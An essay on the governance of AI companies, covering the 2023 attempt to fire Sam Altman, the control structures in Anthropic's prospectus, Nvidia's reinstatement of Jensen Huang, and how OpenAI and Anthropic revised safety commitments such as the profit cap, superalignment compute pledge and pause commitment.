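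The resistance came from people with no formal say in the decision. More than 700 employees signed an open letter threatening to resign and follow Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, unless both came back, as Pringle (2024) reports in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the time, according to Mint's *From Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026). The signatories included Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft, the company's main investor, hired Altman and offered to match the pay of anyone who joined him there. When Altman returned to OpenAI, two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

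Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Altman recalled his earlier remark that the board could fire him. "The board did that," he said. He said he had been confused and caught off guard, but added, "The board did have all of the power there." The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about catastrophic risks, concluded instead that the board, as it turned out, could not fire him.

Altman is right that the board had the formal power to fire him, since the directors dismissed him and someone else took over his job. But the reaction to the dismissal forced its reversal, so Ord is right that the board lacked effective power. The assurance Altman gave in 2023 depends on effective power, because a dismissal that lasts five days does very little to protect the public from a leader who has turned out to be dangerous.

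Ord's conclusion does depend on a single board, which by Sutskever's account was inexperienced and in a hurry. Altman said at Davos that he only began to think about returning when some directors called him the morning after they fired him. If so, at least some of them were wavering before the staff published their letter, and a more determined board might have held out longer. Altman also objected to the arrangement, saying that whoever oversees him has to be accountable too, which is reasonable to ask of directors whom no shareholder could vote out.

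### What the directors had to weigh

A board that wants to fire a chief executive has to guess how everyone else will react. Suppose that the directors care only about the company's mission. They think that dismissing the leader is worth 10 to the mission if the staff stay and 0 if the staff leave, and that keeping him is worth 6. (The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.) If *q* is the chance of an exodus, dismissal is worth on average

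10 × (1 − *q*)

Dismissal is worth more than 6 only if *q*, the chance of an exodus, is below 0.4. At 20 per cent, dismissal is worth 8 and the directors should go ahead. At 70 per cent, it is worth 3 and they should keep a leader they would prefer to replace. The directors may therefore be wise not to try to remove him, even if they are right that he should go and have every legal right to dismiss him.

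The decision depends on how bad the chief executive is. If keeping him were worth only 2, the directors should fire him unless the chance of an exodus was above 80 per cent. A threat of mass resignation therefore protects leaders who are somewhat worse than their likely successors more than it protects disastrous ones. This is only mildly comforting, because a leader who hides bad test results may look only somewhat bad to the directors.

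The value of 0 for the company's collapse is also debatable. When Toner told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, she in effect proposed a higher number. If the collapse were worth 5, perhaps because one fewer lab would be racing to build dangerous systems, the directors could accept up to an 80 per cent chance of an exodus.

But a team that leaves together can keep working together. Microsoft was ready to employ OpenAI's staff, who could have built the same technology at a company with no nonprofit board above it. Directors who thought this would harm the mission might value an exodus at −5 instead. Dismissing the leader would then be better than keeping them only if the chance of an exodus was below about 27 per cent. Having an outside employer ready to hire the team also makes an exodus more likely.

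### How shares and a waiting employer raise the risk

At Davos, Altman praised his employees for being willing to give up so much. Leaving "would have torched everyone's equity", he said, and for many of them that equity was most of their wealth. But their threat to leave worked, so they never had to give it up. Even an employee who cared only about money had good reason to sign the letter making that threat, because the firing had also put the equity at risk. TIME reports that the firing seemed likely to sink OpenAI's valuation of more than 80 billion dollars.

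Suppose an engineer's shares were worth 2 million dollars before the firing. She now expects them to be worth 1 million if her colleagues stay and nothing if they leave. Another company offers her a job that would make her 500,000 dollars better off than having no shares and looking for work. If she puts the chance that her colleagues will leave at *r*, staying is worth (1 − *r*) × 1 million dollars, so she should leave once *r* passes 0.5. If she had no such offer and leaving were worth only 100,000 dollars to her, she would stay until *r* passed 0.9.

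An engineer with an outside job offer will leave on much weaker evidence that her colleagues will leave too, and the open letter provides that evidence. Each new signature makes a mass departure look more likely, which gives the next person a reason to sign. Once almost everyone has signed, even an engineer who thought the directors were right may decide that staying is too risky.

She would do best if the directors changed their minds, because her shares might then be worth 2 million again. That gives her a reason to sign even if she would never resign. An engineer with a salary and no shares would have less reason to care who ran the company, apart from her opinion of the chief executive. Companies use wide employee ownership to keep staff, but it can also lead staff to defend whichever leader they think will keep the share price up.

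None of this proves that OpenAI's employees signed the letter for money. Anna Makanju, a vice president at OpenAI, said at Davos that they believed bringing Altman back was the right thing to do, and many probably did. But their beliefs and their financial interests both favored his return, so we can't tell from the letter which mattered more. A letter defending a decision that made their shares worth less would have been much better evidence of conviction.

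Directors can make an exodus less likely by lining up a successor the staff respect and by explaining their reasons on the first day. They could also ask the largest investors beforehand not to hire the team, but an investor who hears about a dismissal in advance can warn the chief executive, who can then organise his supporters.

### Anthropic's chain of control

After Altman's firing, Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the Long-Term Benefit Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even after it had chosen a majority of the directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. In 2026, Amodei assured the public that he could lose his job, citing the same trust.

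Both statements can be true, because the trustees can act against him only through the directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. But when investors were nervous, Anthropic stressed stability, and when the public was nervous, it stressed that he could be removed. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat of the Altman episode at Anthropic.

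Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. It revised the prospectus in early November and sold shares to the public later that month. Under the terms it describes, the route to removing Amodei looks like this:

1. The existing trustees choose new trustees.
2. The trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.
3. Anthropic's founders normally decide who fills the remaining seats on the board.
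4. The directors can dismiss the chief executive by a majority vote.

The trustees consult Anthropic before they choose a new trustee, so management can give its opinion on who oversees it but cannot vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

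The trustees are accomplished people with little to gain from Anthropic's share price, but none is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If Amodei released a model against the advice of his safety staff, the trustees would probably need someone to explain how serious that was.

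The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and has no expiry date. According to Anthropic, the trust gained its majority on the board by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz calls one of the seats in that majority "trickier" than the others. If the majority is narrow, whoever holds that seat could decide whether Amodei keeps his job.

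*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't order the company to delay a model. They have to persuade the directors they appointed, or replace them with others who will act. A conflict over an imminent release could easily be over before the trustees finished.

Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, also chairs its board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. She sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The stock exchange normally expects independent directors to run that committee, but it exempts companies that someone controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, and this exemption allows Daniela to serve on the committee.

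This doesn't let her pick the trust's directors. Financial Express adds that most of the board is independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees. But Madison advised that people who check one another should have as little say as possible in one another's appointments, and Anthropic used an exemption to do the reverse.

### What the founders' vote covers

Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a company, Founder LLC, that holds another special share, called Class F. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost all shareholder decisions, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9 per cent. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' vote, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could keep it after giving away 98 per cent of their shares.

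The founders can't use this vote to elect or remove the trust's directors. If the trustees put four critics of Amodei on the board, the founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to stop them. They could, however, use it to keep allies in the other seats, who would know about a dismissal in advance and could argue against it.

Amodei doesn't control the founders' share alone either. Each founder still in the group has one vote, so he and his sister have two out of seven, and four founders can decide how to use the share. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes split the same way as the ordinary shareholders' votes. This makes the founders a slightly better check on him than a single owner would be, although they have stayed together since they left OpenAI as a group, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

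The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. According to an earlier CNA report, *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, three of them must also keep a minimum number of shares. Once the founders' share disappears, the ordinary shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, making it harder for an outsider to take over the company quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Until then, the founders have far more say than anyone but the trustees.

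Anthropic says the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It warned that investors' interests may differ from those of the trust and the founders, and that the arrangement could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees' power depends on rules that can be changed. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change them. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the rules without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. The lawyers called this third option a failsafe that protected stockholders against the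 trustees.

This failsafe prompted the doubts in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. Even careful readers found the older documents hard to reconcile. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an essay on the company's charter before it went public, found a clause that seemed to let the trust's stock exist forever unless the trust decided otherwise, and called that reading crazy.

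The sale of shares to the public has made an override by outside investors much less likely. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all agree, so they couldn't win a supermajority of the general vote without the founders' help. Anthropic's strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

The people who can overrule the trust now seem to be insiders. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can do it together. Non-founder employees get Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and allow votes only on certain special matters. According to Mowshowitz, these shares are almost entirely proportional to the ordinary shares employees have pledged to charity, and they expire along with the founders' share.

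If he is right, the trust is now fairly well protected against outside investors but poorly protected against a coalition like the one that brought Altman back. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their way, while Anthropic's employees and founders might only need to vote. Linking the votes to charitable pledges gives more of a say to employees who plan to give their wealth away, which should weaken the financial motive. It does nothing to weaken the other motive, a sincere belief that the mission needs Amodei, which generous employees may hold more strongly than most.

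### What nobody has tried

The trustees have appointed directors, but as far as the public knows, they have never removed one against management's wishes. No board chosen by the trust has ever dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, and nobody has publicly tested what would happen if the founders and employees tried to overrule the trustees. Even if the prospectus sets out the power to remove Amodei clearly, Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore call it a claim.

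A dismissal could fail at Anthropic for the same reasons as at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year. Losing even a fifth of them would hurt the company badly, and its competitors would gladly hire them. Amazon and Google have few votes, but Microsoft's influence in 2023 came from its ability to offer every OpenAI employee a job, not from votes.

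Anthropic has also committed to spending around 450 billion dollars on cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Mowshowitz. It can't cancel most of this spending, so it would still owe the money if its best researchers left. In the earlier example, directors compared 10 with 0, but a company that can't pay debts like these could end up well below 0. Anthropic's cash of more than 110 billion dollars would give it some time to recover.

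Going public has mixed effects on the risk of an exodus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that an IPO could let some employees sell shares they have earned. An engineer who has already sold most of her shares loses less if the price falls after a dismissal, so she has less reason to demand that the directors reverse the decision. But she would also give up less money by leaving, and she might leave if she admires Amodei.

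If resigning from Anthropic also meant leaving Founder LLC, and five of the seven founders resigned, the founders would lose their 50.1 per cent of the vote after 90 days. That might make some of them hesitate to resign in protest, though founders who believed the company had strayed from its purpose might not want to keep voting on its affairs.

For the trustees, the main practical lesson of 2023 is that they would need to prepare for the reaction before removing Amodei. The legal steps are clear enough, but it is much less clear that they would have a successor, an explanation and enough staff support to make the removal last.

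### Founders who control the vote, and OpenAI today

The limits on the board's power are clearer at Meta and xAI, where neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Elon Musk could honestly say, as Altman did in 2023, that the board can fire him. Zuckerberg's super-voting shares give him most of the votes at Meta, so directors who tried to fire him could expect him to replace them. SpaceX now owns xAI, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent sale of shares to the public concentrated power with Musk. A director at either company can still object, resign or warn the public.

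Meta also shows that a founder can ignore his investors for a long time. According to The Straits Times, the company spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns at its annual meetings about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve such concerns. The shareholders could propose changes but could not outvote the founder. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders are in a similar position on most questions, but its founders can't choose most of the board, and no single founder controls their joint vote.

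OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business and can appoint and replace the corporation's directors. The foundation therefore still has strong formal power over Altman. If its own directors wanted him gone, they could in principle appoint corporate directors who would dismiss him.

In June, Fortune described the two companies' structures as similar, but with one key difference. Anthropic's investors could end the trust by a supermajority vote, while OpenAI's investors had no equivalent power over the nonprofit. OpenAI would also have to go back to state attorneys general to change the terms of its October 2025 agreement with them, which is an advantage over a structure that shareholders can amend.

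The agreement may not be permanent. A critic whom Fortune interviewed said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. This is speculation, and the attorneys general could refuse. But the restructuring did not remove the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. Employees still hold shares, rival companies still want to hire them, and investors have more money in the company than they did then.

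### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

In November 2026, Nvidia, which is not a frontier lab but makes chips that many of them depend on, also lost its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then took him back. Early accounts differed on how he had left. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) describes him as ousted, and a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint calls his departure a removal.

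Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" on 12 November after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, according to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The directors accepted his resignation unanimously, though Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) says they did so on 11 November. Huang formally resigned, so it is unclear from Jones's account whether the directors would have fired him if he had refused. Some of his allies argued that the company had pushed him out too quickly.

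On 17 November, Jones said that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. In the meantime, an open letter supporting Huang had attracted more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from people the organisers identified as Nvidia employees. Nvidia had lost about 1.2 trillion dollars in market value between the close on 11 November and the Friday before his return, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Mint. Donald Trump told CNBC that he believed his intervention with the company had mattered.

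The directors explained the decision differently, saying that they had met Huang several times and were satisfied that he had been candid and could lead the company. News reports, which NPR had not confirmed, had linked him to a woman whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. The directors said that information from government officials had convinced them his return posed no risk to national security.

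They may have learned something important in those five days. If so, changing their minds was sensible, not a surrender. But outsiders can't check the explanation. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government to identify the officials who had spoken to the board and reveal what they said. Observer also asked Nvidia whether it had investigated a reported relationship between Huang and another executive, and noted that the company's public statement did not say that it had.

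The case is weak evidence about how a lab's board would behave in a dispute over safety. Huang resigned, his departure had nothing to do with a dangerous product, and Nvidia's directors had to care about a collapse in the share price because protecting shareholders is a large part of their job. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to accept such a loss for the public's benefit.

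The Nvidia case does show that a board can come under enormous pressure without a rival offering to hire the whole staff. The pressure on Nvidia's directors came from investors who were already selling, rather than from employees threatening to leave, as at OpenAI. The shares rose 31.5 per cent when Huang returned, so other boards could see that investors welcomed the decision. Jacob Bourne, an analyst quoted in Observer, compared the reversal to Altman's return and said it raised questions about individual leaders' influence over the future of AI.

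Anthropic had sold its shares to the public only the week before, so its trustees now have to expect a similar reaction. If they tried to fire Amodei, investors would react within minutes, probably before the trustees had finished explaining their decision, and thousands of employees would see the effect on their savings. Trump might not play the same part as he did in the Nvidia case. He has called Anthropic's leaders "leftwing nut jobs", so Amodei could hardly count on his help.

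## Promises that were weakened as commercial stakes grew

Investors and employees can put pressure on a company's promises as well as on its directors. A dismissal makes headlines within minutes, but a company can weaken a safety policy just by posting a new version on its website. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all weakened commitments or let them lapse. What they did differed from case to case, so it helps to separate four verdicts:

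- **Broken:** the company acted against a promise that was still in force.
- **Openly revised:** the company announced a change before acting differently.
- **Unfulfilled:** the company neither did what it had promised nor publicly withdrew the promise.
- **Disputed:** people disagree about what the company promised or did.

The verdicts leave open whether a change was wise, since a company can be right to drop a foolish promise.

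### OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI, which then had about 100 employees, announced that it was setting up a for-profit company because it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the company "capped-profit" because the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

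OpenAI also promised to put its mission ahead of returns for investors. The nonprofit's board would control the company, and only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes. Those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. This warning appeared in big purple boxes at the top of the paperwork. OpenAI allowed for changes, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

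OpenAI had far more at stake by 28 October 2025, when it announced a new structure. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the nonprofit's 26 per cent share at about 130 billion dollars, which implies the whole company was worth about 500 billion. All shareholders now own ordinary shares, with no cap on what they can earn.

A hypothetical example shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose that under the old caps, investors and employees had first claim on OpenAI's payouts, up to a total of 1 trillion dollars. The nonprofit would have received everything above that, whereas under the new structure it would receive 26% of all payouts. It would do better under the caps if total payouts exceeded about 1.35 trillion dollars. With payouts of 1 trillion, it would get nothing under the caps and 260 billion under the new structure. With payouts of 10 trillion, it would get 9 trillion under the caps and 2.6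 trillion under the new structure.

The nonprofit is therefore better off than under the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse off if OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history. But OpenAI had designed the cap for enormous success. In 2019, it expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which would make up some of the difference by giving it a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

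In a 2025 letter, which Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes, Altman argued that the cap made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI. That is a real change in circumstances. But if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the cap would seldom take effect, and investors would lose little by keeping it. OpenAI's other reason, that it needed a structure that would help it raise money and keep talented staff, explains the change better. (The cap had started to loosen before then. In 2023, The Economist reported a rule change that would let it rise.)

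Obsolete notes that investors in OpenAI's two latest funding rounds could reportedly take back 26.6 billion dollars, plus interest, if the company did not remove the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. OpenAI nevertheless announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge, but did not make clear what had happened to the investors' rights. Keeping the nonprofit in charge counts in OpenAI's favour, at least as far as formal power goes.

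It is harder to judge how much power the nonprofit has in practice. Almost all the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, as it is now called, also sit on the board of the business. If they used their power to replace that board, they would mostly be replacing themselves. At first Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, was the only director who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI promised that a second would join him within a year. One reason OpenAI gives for the overlap is "to avoid fragmented governance". A separate board would be a better check, though more awkward for management.

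OpenAI also changed its stated priorities. In 2019 it put its mission ahead of returns, but it now wants its mission and its commercial success to "advance together". As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to pursue its mission, but Marquis (2025) argues in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* that this duty is weak in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered. Delaware law doesn't require measurable goals, and it lets a company keep its report on its public benefit private. Only shareholders can sue, although most of the harm from AI would fall on other people.

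OpenAI openly revised its profit cap after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. People disagree about whether it kept its promise of nonprofit control. The nonprofit can still choose who runs the company, but it has less reason to use that power and fewer independent people to exercise it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of stealing a charity. He claimed that they had exploited his support for an altruistic project and then gotten rich by turning it into an ordinary business.

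Musk's claims included breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, he wanted more than $100 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the conversion. OpenAI replied that he was suing to help xAI.

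The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. In May, all nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Engadget. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so the ruling doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises or that Musk won the argument and lost on a technicality.

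Even if Musk had sued in time and won, the court might not have restored OpenAI's old structure. Engadget describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials, meaning the attorneys general who had negotiated with OpenAI. An outsider who believes a charity has broken its promises depends mostly on those officials, and they had already accepted the new structure. The case produced two weeks of public testimony but no ruling on whether OpenAI's early statements of purpose were binding.

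### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a more measurable promise on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said the problem needed solving within four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, would lead it. They wrote that OpenAI would spend a fifth of the "compute" it had secured so far on the problem, spread over those four years. ("Compute" means computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips.)

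In May 2024, both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 people left. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for more between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

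Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike's public account supports theirs. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported two years later that the actual figure was around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could mean 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after the announcement. At 5 per cent a year, the team should have received a little over 4 per cent by then. If the New Yorker measured against the same total, OpenAI fell well short of that. The magazine's figures would fit the plan that left nearly everything to the fourth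 year, but the team did not last that long.

OpenAI could still defend itself. The four years don't end until July 2027, and in its 2023 announcement OpenAI dedicated the computing power to a research problem that it expected "many teams" to work on. After the resignations, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took seriously the possibility that this would help, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. If other teams have since used large amounts of computing power for alignment, OpenAI could publish the figures. Until it does, the promise is best judged unfulfilled.

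OpenAI's growth alone doesn't explain why it failed to keep its promise. It had pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If its computing power later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would be only 2 per cent of the new total, so in that sense growth made the promise easier to keep. The promise was hard to keep because chips were scarce and other teams wanted them immediately.

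Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, which led to the team losing Sutskever, its most influential supporter. But another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If so, OpenAI may never have made a serious plan to keep its promise, and its growing commercial stakes over the following months were not the reason it dropped it.

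### Permission to follow a careless rival

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, in December 2023 and called it "a living document", warning readers that it would change. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The second version, published in April 2025, dropped the "medium" label and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI released a highly capable model.

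The new version also included an exception. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the reasoning: a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its requirements only if it

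- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

By then investors had valued OpenAI at about 300 billion dollars, and it could have lost customers as well as prestige during a long delay. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

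The clause makes some sense. Suppose a rival releases a model to the public that explains how to make a virus more dangerous. If OpenAI's model refuses the same question, a would-be attacker can ask the rival's model, so the refusal protects fewer people than before. But it still protects some, because the rival might withdraw its model the following month, and an attacker may learn more from two models than from one.

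The requirement to stay above the rival also helps less than it seems to, because the least careful company could end up setting the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 3. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 4, as long as it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. If every other careful lab adopted the same clause, they could all drop to 4 too. Each could truthfully say that its own decision made little difference, but together they would have removed most of the protection.

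OpenAI revised its policy openly, and stating in advance when a promise won't apply is at least honest. The clause's main weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions have been met. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, arguing that political manipulation did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that other policies would deal with it. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

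### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind. Anthropic later treated this implicit requirement as a firm promise, describing the October 2024 version of the policy as keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

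On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will try to persuade others to follow the industry-wide recommendations, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. By that summer, a Bloomberg film's title put the company's value at $965 billion.

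Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and Anthropic needs to catch up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. But the remaining commitment does not cover the case where several labs are close in capability and at least one is careless, which is when a pause would be hardest and perhaps most needed.

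#### The case for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

1. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and better models had usually arrived by the time they ended.
2. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
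3. Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. A study by RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that the highest level of security against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. The company says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That decision deserves some credit, since outsiders would have had more trouble noticing looser definitions.

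The central argument is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped and others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models or influence what happened next. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

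The argument could be right, but it depends on a comparison that is hard to make. In a made-up example, Anthropic's work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and all its rivals together add 10. If Anthropic pauses and its rivals behave as before, the total falls from 12 to 10. If they become more reckless without Anthropic's example and research, and their share rises to 13, the pause has increased the total risk. The pause reduces the total only if it raises the rivals' share by less than 2 points. Nobody knows how much their share would rise, and Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if the answer were that it should pause.

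#### What the critics answer

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

The critics' best point is that a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and in 2023 anyone could foresee that Anthropic would have rivals. People often compared the policy to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. The employees may have misunderstood the policy, but the company let people rely on what they said.

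Critics can also use Anthropic's account of its own influence against it. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. If its example helped raise standards, dropping its commitment to pause may help lower them. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Any lab, including those that care much less about safety, can argue against pausing unless others do, and if they all accept that argument, none will ever pause.

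Anthropic would reply that governments should solve this problem by binding everyone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. That is a good argument for regulation but a weaker one for giving up the promise before regulation arrives, because a company that stops at great expense gives governments an unusually strong reason to take the danger seriously.

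By the definitions above, Anthropic openly revised its promise. The company says it made the change before reaching the levels whose safeguards it could not provide, so it had not yet trained a model that the old rule would have forbidden on those grounds. But a promise to stop despite pressure to continue is of little use if the company can cancel it when that pressure comes. The critics are right to complain about that, even if "broken" is too strong.

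Anthropic had made smaller revisions before. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would not change the risk much. The explanation is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic changed the standard just as it had to meet it.

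### Google's weapons pledge and xAI's legal status

Google made its promise under pressure from thousands of employees who had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In June 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". They also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

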